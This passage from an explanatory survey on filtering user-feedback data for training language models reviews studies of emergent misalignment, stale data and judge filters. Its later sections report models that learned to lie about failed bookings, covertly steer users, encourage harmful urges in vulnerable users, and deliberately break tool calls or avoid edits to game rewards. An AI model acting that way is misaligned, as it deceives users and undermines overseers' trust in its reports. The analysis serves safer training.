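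Later experiments mostly support this account. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small set of such directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity before the narrow training predicts how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If they are right, training tends towards broad misalignment unless something prevents it.

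The source of the text also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant features to web documents about villains, domination and similar themes. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on requests and answers generated from the same content did. This suggests that articles and posts entering a data stream are less of a concern than chat logs, which, like the generated data, consist of requests and model-written answers.

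In a real stream, bad examples would be mixed with good ones. Wang and colleagues varied the mixture and found mild misalignment once 75% of the code examples were insecure, or once 25% of the health answers were wrong. Dubiński and colleagues show that these thresholds depend on the test. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the training data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

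A second experiment used recipes, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, the model behaved normally when a user complained of boredom on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A developer whose bad data come from one part of the product could easily miss such damage, because a general test contains few prompts from that part.

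None of these experiments trained a model on real users' feedback over many rounds, and most of the bad answers were deliberately wrong. A coding assistant could still have a milder version of the problem, because programmers who do not notice a security flaw will accept insecure code, and training will then reward the model for writing it. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models did not become broadly malicious, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

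### Stale data

Answers from an older version of the model distort the average in the policy gradient formula. Suppose the older version gave an answer a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.1. The answer then appears in the log five times as often as it should, so its reward has five times the influence it should. The developer can correct this by multiplying the example's contribution by the ratio of the current probability to the older one, here 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

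This correction becomes unreliable for long answers, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current model is 2% more likely than the old one to write each of 100 tokens, the ratio is 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2. A few examples with large ratios can dominate an update. Training methods therefore limit the ratios, which makes the updates steadier but leaves part of the error uncorrected.

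Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, tested how much a developer can reuse old data. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to obey a list of rules while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and was told after each one whether it had worked. A program checked the answers and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and kept the resulting conversations in a store that they drew on repeatedly for training. They limited the number of updates each example could stay in the store, and call this limit the maximum age.

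Without training, the model withstood 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt, but only 27.2% when the attacker had three. The table gives results against the attacker with three attempts. Forgetting is the drop, in percentage points, from the model's best result on an earlier group of scenarios to its final result on that group.

| Method | Final success | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting |
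|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – | – |
| Past feedback in the prompt, no training | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are standard forms of reinforcement learning that use the numerical reward. In SDPO, the teacher is a slowly changing copy of the model with the checker's written feedback in its prompt, much like the assistant with the hint in *OpenClaw-RL*. The model forgot something under all three methods, so using reinforcement learning does not rule out forgetting.

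Reusing examples helped at first. With REINFORCE++, the final success rate rose from 31.2% when examples were at most one update old to 35.8% at five updates and 43.9% at 25, but training collapsed at 50. SDPO kept improving over the same range, from 45.3% to 75.2%. Fallah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the growing mismatch between the current model and the versions that generated the examples. The REINFORCE++ runs already included a small KL penalty (β = 0.01), so a weak penalty does not always prevent this collapse.

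However, the experiment does not fully separate the effects of old data and repeated data. Raising the maximum age also lets the model train on the same example more often, which can do harm even if the example is recent. A cleaner test would vary only the age and hold the number of uses constant. SDPO's advantage also cannot come only from tolerating old examples better, since it learns from written feedback and was already ahead at a maximum age of one. The experiment used a single small model and 100 scenarios, so other developers cannot adopt the ages of 25 and 50 as limits.

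### Telling the causes apart

A fall in users' satisfaction could come from any of these causes, and the remedies differ. A developer can narrow down the cause by comparing several measurements before and after an update.

| Cause | Typical measurements | Experiment that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | New task improves, older benchmarks fall, KL divergence on new prompts is large | Add examples of the older tasks and retrain |
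| Wrong targets | Reward rises, independent experts rate the same answers lower, older benchmarks may hold steady | Correct the labels or change the reward weights and retrain |
| Spread from bad examples | Harmful answers on topics absent from the new data, or on prompts that resemble the bad examples | Remove the suspect examples and retrain |
| Stale data | Reward fluctuates or collapses, current and logged probabilities differ widely | Collect new answers to the same prompts and retrain |

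The retraining should start from the last good checkpoint and change one thing at a time. Even this can miss a combined effect, as OpenAI found when changes that had each looked beneficial alone together produced a sycophantic model. One cause can also lead to another. For instance, wrong ratings may reward insecure code, and the insecure code may then affect behaviour in other conversations.

### When drift is harmless or useful to train on

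Much drift needs no remedy. If tax questions replace some of the programming questions and the model already answers both well, training may change it very little. In the reinforcement learning that Shenfeld and colleagues used, an answer's reward matters only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that the model always answers correctly produces no update, however common it becomes. Seegmiller and Preum measured three kinds of shift and found that drift over time was the least harmful.

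In other cases the harm comes from leaving the model as it is. The attacker in *CLaaS* kept changing its approach, and the untrained model withstood little more than a quarter of the attacks. Training on those attacks nearly tripled the model's success rate, and the model also improved on scenarios it had not yet seen. Further training can also repair earlier damage. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to reduce the misalignment caused by training on insecure code to 0.1% on their test. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can leave misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the bad data.

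After concept shift, a model needs new data if it has to answer from its weights. After the rise in sales tax, a model might give the new rate a probability of 0.01, and an update with correct recent answers might raise this to 0.95. Counting only two outcomes, the new rate and anything else, the KL divergence of the updated model from the old one is about 4.2 on that question. This update improves the model, but its divergence is more than ten times the 0.37 for the chatbot that became worse by learning to praise nine business plans out of ten.

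## How incoming data are filtered before training

In practice, developers filter data in several steps. They remove private data and duplicates, apply fixed rules, and run classifiers or language models over the rest. Some also score examples using the probabilities the model assigns to them, the model's internal activity, or the record of the user who supplied them. All these steps change the data stream in the same mathematical way.

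### The effect on the distribution

Write z for one log entry. The stream delivers z with probability p(z), and the filter accepts it with probability a(z). The model then trains on the distribution

q(z) = a(z) · p(z) / Z,

where Z is the share of the stream that the filter accepts. A filter that gives examples less weight instead of dropping them has the same form, with the weight in place of a(z). Because a filter only multiplies, it can't supply anything the stream lacks.

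Suppose 100,000 conversations arrive and 2% of them are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Suppose also that a new topic makes up 10% of the good traffic, and that most of the wrong rejections fall on it:

| | Good, new topic | Good, other topics | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 9,800 | 88,200 | 2,000 |
| Rejected | 3,920 | 980 | 1,800 |
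| Kept | 5,880 | 87,220 | 200 |

The filter reduces harmful conversations from 2% of the data to about 0.21%, but it also rejects 4,900 good ones. These make up 73% of the 6,700 rejected conversations, because good conversations are so much more common than harmful ones. If only 0.2% of the traffic were harmful, about 97% of the conversations the same filter rejected would be good.

After filtering, the new topic's share of the good conversations falls from 10% to 6.3%. The filter rejects 5% of good conversations overall, but 40% of those on the new topic and only 1.1% of the others. If the topic reflects a real change in what users need, the filter has removed data the model should learn from. A developer can't see this difference in the overall error rate, but can detect it by checking a sample of rejected conversations separately for each topic.

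The formula does not limit how far an update moves the weights. In the digit example above, a perfect filter would have accepted every label, but supervised training still moved the network far from the original.

### Private data and duplicates

The first step edits each raw conversation log or drops it. *TrajLong* (2026) describes three layers of privacy protection for logs of real software and office tasks. The first layer replaces identifiers, the second excludes all logs from certain organisations, and the third screens the meaning of each task for confidential information. A language model checks for harmful intent separately, because a harmless task can still contain private information.

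*Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026) warns that pattern-based redaction, which searches for things like the format of a telephone number, can miss identifiers that depend on context. For example, a neighbour would recognise a user who mentions being the only dentist in a particular village, even if the user gives no name or number.

Developers remove duplicates partly to keep a model from memorising them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for removing them in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. How much is removed depends on what counts as a duplicate. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes dropping WildChat conversations with identical content, which reduced the collection by 1.4%, from 837,989 to 826,319. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead counted seven-word sequences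 in the opening prompts and found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations. Removing all such near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. This method can still miss translations of the same prompt.

In online training, repeated prompts can also show how common a question is. If 5,000 people ask for the sales tax rate in the same words on the day it changes, keeping only one copy makes the question look rare. Keeping a limited number of copies would reduce the influence of automated prompts while preserving some evidence of demand.

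### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks an example's text or account data and either keeps or removes the example. Rules take little compute, and a developer can see why an example failed, but they often remove more than their target. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes filtering a larger version of WildChat to exclude one prolific user. The researchers removed every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from a video game. One character is called Monika, so a rule that matches only the name would also remove a request for a birthday poem for someone else called Monika.

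Filtering users by activity can change the population more than filtering by content. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a rule against repeated blocks of text removed 5,777 apparently automated accounts and left 92,557 users. The next rule kept only users with at least three conversations and more than 15 messages, which removed 82% of them and left 16,573. This suited a study of personal preferences, which needs long histories. In online training, the same rule would discard light users, who asked about a wider range of things in Seegmiller and Preum's analysis.

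A filtering rule can also work against the purpose of the training. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a model on what users write after an unsatisfactory answer. They drop conversations of more than ten turns to keep the data focused. But they also report that 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn are renewed attempts that contain feedback, so the rule discards some of the conversations richest in feedback.

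### Classifiers and language-model judges

A classifier takes a conversation and returns a probability, such as the probability that it is abusive. A language-model judge also takes written criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. Judges can make distinctions that are hard to write as rules. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then asks for it to be vegan, the correction is right for that user but not for everyone who asks for pasta. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to separate such personal wishes from corrections that should apply to all users. The model classed 47.9% of the feedback as general, and a human annotator who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 86.1% of them.

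A filter's recall is the share of bad examples that it rejects, and its precision is the share of its rejections that were really bad. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), which trains agents to write code for three-dimensional scenes, reports a recall of 91.1% and a precision of 87.2% for a judge with a written rubric, measured against human reviewers. The filter in the worked example has nearly the same recall but a precision of only 27%, because bad examples are much rarer there. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter's precision on one stream will hold on another.

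Judges also make systematic mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve flawed answers, once with a user's feedback and once without it. They then selected the cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the flaw, so that a good judge should always have preferred it. The judge was Gemini-3.1-Pro, and ties counted as failures:

| Source of the flawed answers | Improved by Gemini-3-Flash | Improved by Qwen3-8B |
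|---|---|---|
| Errors inserted by the researchers | 54.6% correct | 80.9% correct |
| Real conversations | 34% correct | 54% correct |

The judge did worst on flaws that the stronger model could not fix unaided. It also tended to favour changes of style over corrections of substance. Such a filter could therefore reject feedback where the model has most to learn from it. The figures for real conversations are less certain, because another model labelled whether each flaw had been fixed, and its labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the inserted errors, the kappa was 0.81. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the judge's choices but did not train a model on them.

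Some of these weaknesses matter less if the judge has to cite evidence and someone reviews its verdicts. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process for a food-delivery customer-service agent run by the Chinese company Meituan. An external model inspects the agent's conversations, and a further review confirms each failure. The next step determines whether the agent, a tool or a written procedure was at fault. Only conversations in which the agent itself made the error become training data. Each is cut off at the first wrong decision and paired with a verified correction.

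CARE also accounts for policy changes. It evaluates each conversation against the policy in force at the time, which is part of the agent's prompt. If the refund rules change, the prompt changes too, so an old conversation remains a correct example of following the old rules. Including the policy in the prompt thus turns what would have been concept shift into covariate shift.

Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. User satisfaction with the trained model started 4.6 percentage points below that of the model it was meant to replace and ended 1.7 points above it. Jiang and colleagues' ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a system) compare ways of learning from the repairs, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from selecting the data.

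### Scores from the model's own probabilities

A language model can itself measure how well a text fits a given collection. The classic method comes from Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*. They start with a small collection I of the kind of text they want, and a large mixed collection N. They train one language model on I and another on a random sample of N. For each sentence s in N they compute the difference

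H_I(s) − H_N(s),

and keep the sentence if the difference is below a threshold T. H_I(s) is the cross-entropy of the sentence under the first model, which is the loss per word: the average of −log P(word) given the words before it. A low score means that the sentence is more typical of the wanted text than of the mixture.

If N contains a hidden part with the same distribution as I, then by Bayes' rule the probability that s belongs to this part is proportional to P(s|I)/P(s|N). The loss gap is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the length of s. Without the division, the score mostly measured length. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the undivided score had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, compared with 0.04 for the loss gap.

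Moore and Lewis tested the method by selecting text from 3.4 billion words of general English to train a model of European Parliament proceedings. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on the whole collection gave a perplexity of 135, while training on the best-scoring text, less than 7% of the collection, gave 101. Selecting by H_I alone gave 124 at best, with 36% of the text. The second model is useful because some sentences are easy for any model to predict, whatever their subject.

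In online training, I could be a set of trusted conversations and N the new stream. A new topic would then score badly. Suppose a question about the new sales tax has a loss of 6.0 under the trusted model and 4.5 under the stream's model, which gives a score of 1.5. A familiar programming question with losses of 4.0 and 4.6 scores −0.6. A threshold of zero therefore keeps the programming question and drops the tax question. The score also barely indicates whether a sentence is true, since sentences that give the old and the new tax rate differ by a single number.

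*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Axelrod, 2017) lists three further problems. If the two collections have the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the sentences can't be ranked. The selected sentences may not cover the full range of the target text. The only way to find a good threshold is to train a model with each of several candidates.

At each training step, a newer method, *TailSFT* (2026), leaves out the examples whose loss has fallen most since training began. This avoids updating the model on what it has already learned. However, an incorrect example that the model hasn't yet learned stays in the training data, because its loss has barely fallen.

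### Scores from internal activity

Developers can screen training data with persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. As Lambert explains, a persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a personality trait. A program can find this direction from a written description of the trait. It can prompt the model to answer the same questions with and without the trait, then subtract the average activity without the trait from the average activity with it.

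Let v be the direction for sycophancy, scaled to length one, and h(x, y) the model's average activity as it processes answer y to prompt x. A screening score is

v · [ h(x, y) − h(x, y₀) ],

where y is the answer in the training data and y₀ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. The subtraction is useful because some prompts produce flattering answers from any model. A high score means that the example would probably push the model towards sycophancy. The developer can drop such examples or inspect them, and can average the scores to compare whole datasets before training on any of them.

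This comparison suits supervised updates on answers that the model did not write. In a live chat log, the answer usually comes from a recent version of the same model, so y and y₀ will tend to have similar scores. For training on ratings, comparing high-rated answers with low-rated ones would make more sense. If answers with a thumbs-up lie further along the sycophancy direction than those with a thumbs-down, training on the ratings is likely to strengthen sycophancy. Both comparisons cover only traits that the developer has thought to describe. For example, training on an answer that gives a wrong tax rate in a neutral tone may not move the model along any of these directions.

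A model's internal activity can also indicate how useful a training example is. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) scores science questions by the activity in 250 of a model's internal connections. Fine-tuning on the top-scoring 30% gave better results than on a random selection. The questions were a fixed, exam-style set rather than a stream of user data.

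### Weighting users by reliability

A single message is often ambiguous, but people who supply bad data tend to do so repeatedly. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, used this to separate helpful users from trolls. In their test, users label messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. A model trained on other parts of the data estimates the probability p that the message is unsafe. The trustworthiness f of a label is p if the user chose "unsafe" and 1 − p if the user chose "safe". The score for an example z is then

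score(z) = α · f(z) + (1 − α) · (average f of the same user's other examples),

where α sets how much the example itself counts. Suppose a user labels an insult as safe, the model gives p = 0.6, and α is 0.5. The label has a trustworthiness of 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65, but if they average 0.3, the score is only 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the label in the first case and removes it in the second.

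Ju and colleagues compared this combined score with simpler methods. The table gives the error rate of the trained classifier on clean data. In every column except the first, half the users in the training data were trolls. Standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled all of them safe.

| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls |
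|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove exactly the wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Information about users clearly helped against standard trolls, especially when combined with a check of each example. Against gaslight trolls, all of these filters made the classifier worse. The model that judged the labels had been trained on the trolls' data, and the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind. Removing both suspicious users and suspicious examples also discarded many correctly labelled examples. With standard trolls, only 54% of what it removed was mislabelled.

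Ju and colleagues also had crowdworkers review 527 messages that members of the public had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. A filter that also used each user's other messages identified the poor ones better than a filter that used each message alone. The work is now mainly of historical interest. The classifier had 128 million weights, each experiment used about 200 training messages, and they did not study repeated rounds of training.

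Any such method still has two problems. A new account has no history, so a group that opens many accounts starts with a clean record. And a filter that measures reliability by agreement with a model will rate people as unreliable when they know something the model does not, such as the well-informed users who are the first to contradict its old answer after a tax rise.

### Whether filtering improves the trained model

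The clearest evidence on user conversations comes from Jin and colleagues. They took WildChat conversations in which the user had asked for a better answer, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its answer in light of that message. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. To filter these pairs before training, they relied mainly on a reward model, which scores answers for quality. They discarded a rewrite if it scored below the original. They also discarded pairs in which the original was short or scored very badly, or the two scores were far apart, because these are signs of an unclear prompt.

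Without this filtering, training raised scores by 2.5 points on a test built from real users' conversations and by 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. With it, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. The 17.7-point gain is uncertain, because the scores in Jin and colleagues' main results imply a gain of about 22 points, but either way most of the benefit depended on the filter.

Language models graded these tests, however, and may have shared some of the reward model's preferences. In a separate trial, ten people preferred the filtered model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons, but they did not rate a model trained without the filter. Jin and colleagues also used a fixed set of conversations, whereas a model that learns from its own stream of conversations over many rounds may start to produce answers that pass the filter without being better.

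Other results fit the view that raw feedback makes poor training data. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi trained models on signals from users' feedback and found gains on one benchmark but none on a harder one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback is more useful than such studies suggest, because automatic judges undervalue the corrections it leads to. Both could be right, since feedback may contain real information even if most of the log is unsuitable for training.

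In *3DCodeFactory*, models trained on filtered attempts scored higher than models trained on a random sample of unfiltered ones. The advantage was 7.1 points for a model with 9 billion weights and 3.1 points for one with 27 billion. This suggests that larger models may need filtering less, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and these came from different generations of the Qwen family.

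### Large models and unfiltered data

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, make a much stronger claim of this kind about pretraining. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes, often with many passes over the same text, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections.

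For a model with 15 million weights, four of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the unfiltered sample throughout, but for models with 330 million weights or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five. Adding strings of random letters did large models little harm, and adding web pages with the words in random order eventually helped them, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

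Even on this account, filtering web text remains worthwhile for now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a developer would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, before training on all of Common Crawl gave better results than training on one standard filtered version.

They argue that language models tolerate covariate shift well but are harmed by wrong labels. For example, a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. They did not test this by training models on false statements, but they did search Common Crawl for pages on questions from four academic subjects. Pages supporting the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages contradicting it. Another of their results suggests that bad data do little damage if the model can distinguish them from good data. The model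 trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first word of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled.

This applies only in part to user feedback. It suggests that a developer with a large model need not worry much about odd prompts, clumsy writing and new topics. But bad feedback often looks just like good feedback, since a thumbs-up for empty praise is the same signal as a thumbs-up for an honest critique. Wrong labels may also be far more common in a chat log than on web pages about astronomy.

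Online updates are also brief, whereas Mohri and colleagues' models benefited from unfiltered text only after long training on it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of writer, while a supervised update teaches it how to answer its own users. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, 6,000 bad answers were enough to change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Mohri and colleagues limit their conclusions to pretraining.

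Their mathematics does apply to feedback, at least roughly. They assume that a model's answer to a question reflects the answers to similar questions in its training data. Let c be the share of these that are correct, and let r be the filter's acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by its acceptance rate for correct ones. After filtering, the correct share is

c / ( c + (1 − c) · r ),

so the filter helps only if r is below one, however much harmful or badly written material it removes.

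Suppose that a week after the rise in sales tax, 20% of the logged answers give the new rate. A judge whose knowledge predates the change accepts 95% of the answers with the old rate but only 50% of those with the new one. Then r is 1.9, and the share of correct answers falls from 20% to about 12%, so the developer would have done better without the filter. A judge that looks up the current rate might accept 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, which would raise the share of correct answers to about 70%.

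## What gets past a filter

Each filter described so far checks a fixed collection of data. In online training, the model learns from whatever the filter accepts and then writes the next batch, so the filter's mistakes affect the data it has to check next.

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate every answer that passes the filter and gets a thumbs-up. Write a(y) for the share of answers of type y that the filter accepts, and s(y) for the share that get a thumbs-up. If the model fits these data exactly, each round changes its probabilities to

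πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · a(y) · s(y) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Over n rounds, an answer's starting probability is multiplied by (a · s)ⁿ before this rescaling. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking fails:

| Chatbot's answer | Share at start | Thumbs-up | Passes filter | Share after 1 round | Share after 10 rounds |
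|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the error | 97% | 30% | 100% | 97.6% | 21% |
| Claims the booking succeeded | 2% | 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Talks the user out of booking | 1% | 60% | 90% | 1.8% | 79% |

After one round the filter seems to work, because lying has become rarer and steering is still below 2%. After ten rounds steering dominates, since its product a · s is 0.54, compared with 0.3 for admitting the error and 0.09 for lying. Without the filter, lying would have reached about 99%. The unchanged filter's recall also falls, from 63% of the bad answers in the first batch to about 10% once nearly all of them are attempts at steering. Real updates fit the data less exactly, so the number of rounds is not a forecast.

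### A test with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such a loop with language models simulating the users. They started from the safety-trained model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In each round, the current model held conversations, and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model with KTO, which makes thumbs-up answers more likely and thumbs-down answers less likely. KTO also keeps the model near a reference model, here with β = 0.1, so the results arose despite some of this restraint.

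The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme:

| Setting | What the model learned without a filter | What filtering left in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to give in to a harmful urge | Encouraging drug use, theft or violence | Mostly borderline cases |
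| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Claiming success, or casting doubt on the trip | Subtle steering |
| Advice: the user is unsure about a risky action | Leaving out the dangers | Subtle nudging |
| Politics: the user expresses a political view | Agreeing with even extreme views | Mostly borderline cases |

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then added users who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the others properly. A profile in the prompt distinguished the two groups, so the model could harm the 2% without lowering its ratings from the other 98%. The selection of conversations may have strengthened the effect. Only 6.25% of the conversations counted as positive examples, so if all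 conversations were ranked together, 2% of the users could supply up to 32% of those examples.

The model learned the harmful behaviour even when the profile did not mention gullibility. In one variant, vulnerable users differed only in liking red rather than blue, and the model learned it faster than with the original profiles. In another, nothing in the opening distinguished the two groups, so the model had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

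Williams and colleagues tried four filters, all using the language model GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The first asked the judge whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful, and the second added a list of principles to the question. The third had the judge rate harm from 1 to 5 and dropped conversations rated above 2. The fourth used the same judge as the first but trained on the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of dropping them. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and their benefits were not additive when the researchers combined them.

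In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer the user away from booking, for example by questioning whether the weather suited the trip. This is harder to detect, and the user may never find out that the booking failed. The judge's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception, yet it did not filter out these replies.

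Williams and colleagues explain the two pairs of settings differently. In booking and advice, the judge failed to recognise subtle manipulation, and much of it therefore stayed in the training data. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, and the ones it accepted were much milder than the model's usual output. The model still learned harmful behaviour from these borderline cases. So a filter can remove nearly everything it was designed to remove without stopping the behaviour, if the remaining examples encourage it.

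Mixing general safety data into the training reduced harm in the therapy setting only a little, even when such data made up as much as 75% of the mixture. But the model scored better on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence.

These results have several weaknesses. No real users took part, and the booking tool failed every time. The simulated error message also included an instruction to the assistant not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made steering more likely than it would be in a real product. GPT-4o-mini both filtered the data and judged most of the outcomes, so the measurements may miss the same behaviour the filter missed.

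Williams and colleagues repeated the unfiltered training with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and again saw harmful behaviour rise. They also point to a study with human participants by Wen and colleagues, in which training on evaluators' feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites both studies, along with later work by Hu and colleagues, as evidence that feedback, bad training examples and biased users can make models manipulative or dishonest. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of filters, so the shift from lying to steering has less support than the general risk.

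### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor found a similar problem in a commercial product, Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, which looks like ordinary data cleaning. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

This worked because a discarded example has zero weight in the update, and zero is better than a penalty. Cursor has not published the rewards involved, but simple numbers show the effect. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of solving a task. Trying then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Let π be the probability that the model tries, and 1 − π the probability that it breaks the call. The policy gradient changes the log-odds of trying in proportion to

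π · (1 − π) · (R_try − R_break),

where R_try and R_break are the average rewards. If π is 0.9 and broken calls are discarded, R_break is 0 and the result is 0.9 · 0.1 · (−0.6) = −0.054, so the model tries less often. The broken calls themselves contribute nothing to the update. Their probability rises because training pushes down the alternative, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. With a reward of −1 for a broken call, the result becomes 0.9 · 0.1 · (−0.6 + 1) = +0.036, and the model tries more often. Discarding broken calls gives the model an incentive to break the call whenever the chance of success is below 50%, and the penalty removes that incentive.

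A reward of zero can also be useful, as when Tab shows no suggestion. The mistake with Composer was to give zero to an outcome nobody wanted. Developers who train with rewards should therefore check what the model gains when the filter drops an example, especially if the model's own behaviour can cause the filter to drop it.

Williams and colleagues' fourth filter used the same remedy but was not clearly better than the others. This is probably because a judge can penalise only the manipulation it detects, while a program can recognise every invalid tool call.

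### Questions in place of edits

Composer also exploited its reward in a way that left no bad examples for a filter to find. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often the right response to an unclear request, and most would probably have passed an inspection of single conversations. The problem showed only in the overall share of responses that contained edits.

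According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant the incentive never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but has not published the new formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than on a simulated benchmark. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, but people who need working code will complain, so each trick produces a bug report. This is plausible for a missing edit, which a programmer notices at once, but less reassuring when users cannot see the failure or when they like the harmful answer, as in the booking and therapy settings.

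### Traits hidden in ordinary text

Sometimes a careful reading of every example would not reveal the problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and train a student model on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then answer "cat" far more often than it did before training.

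The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased texts, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training on the paraphrases still raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. The increases for eagles were 11.1 and 12.8 points. The paper suggests recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits, since inspecting the text is not enough.

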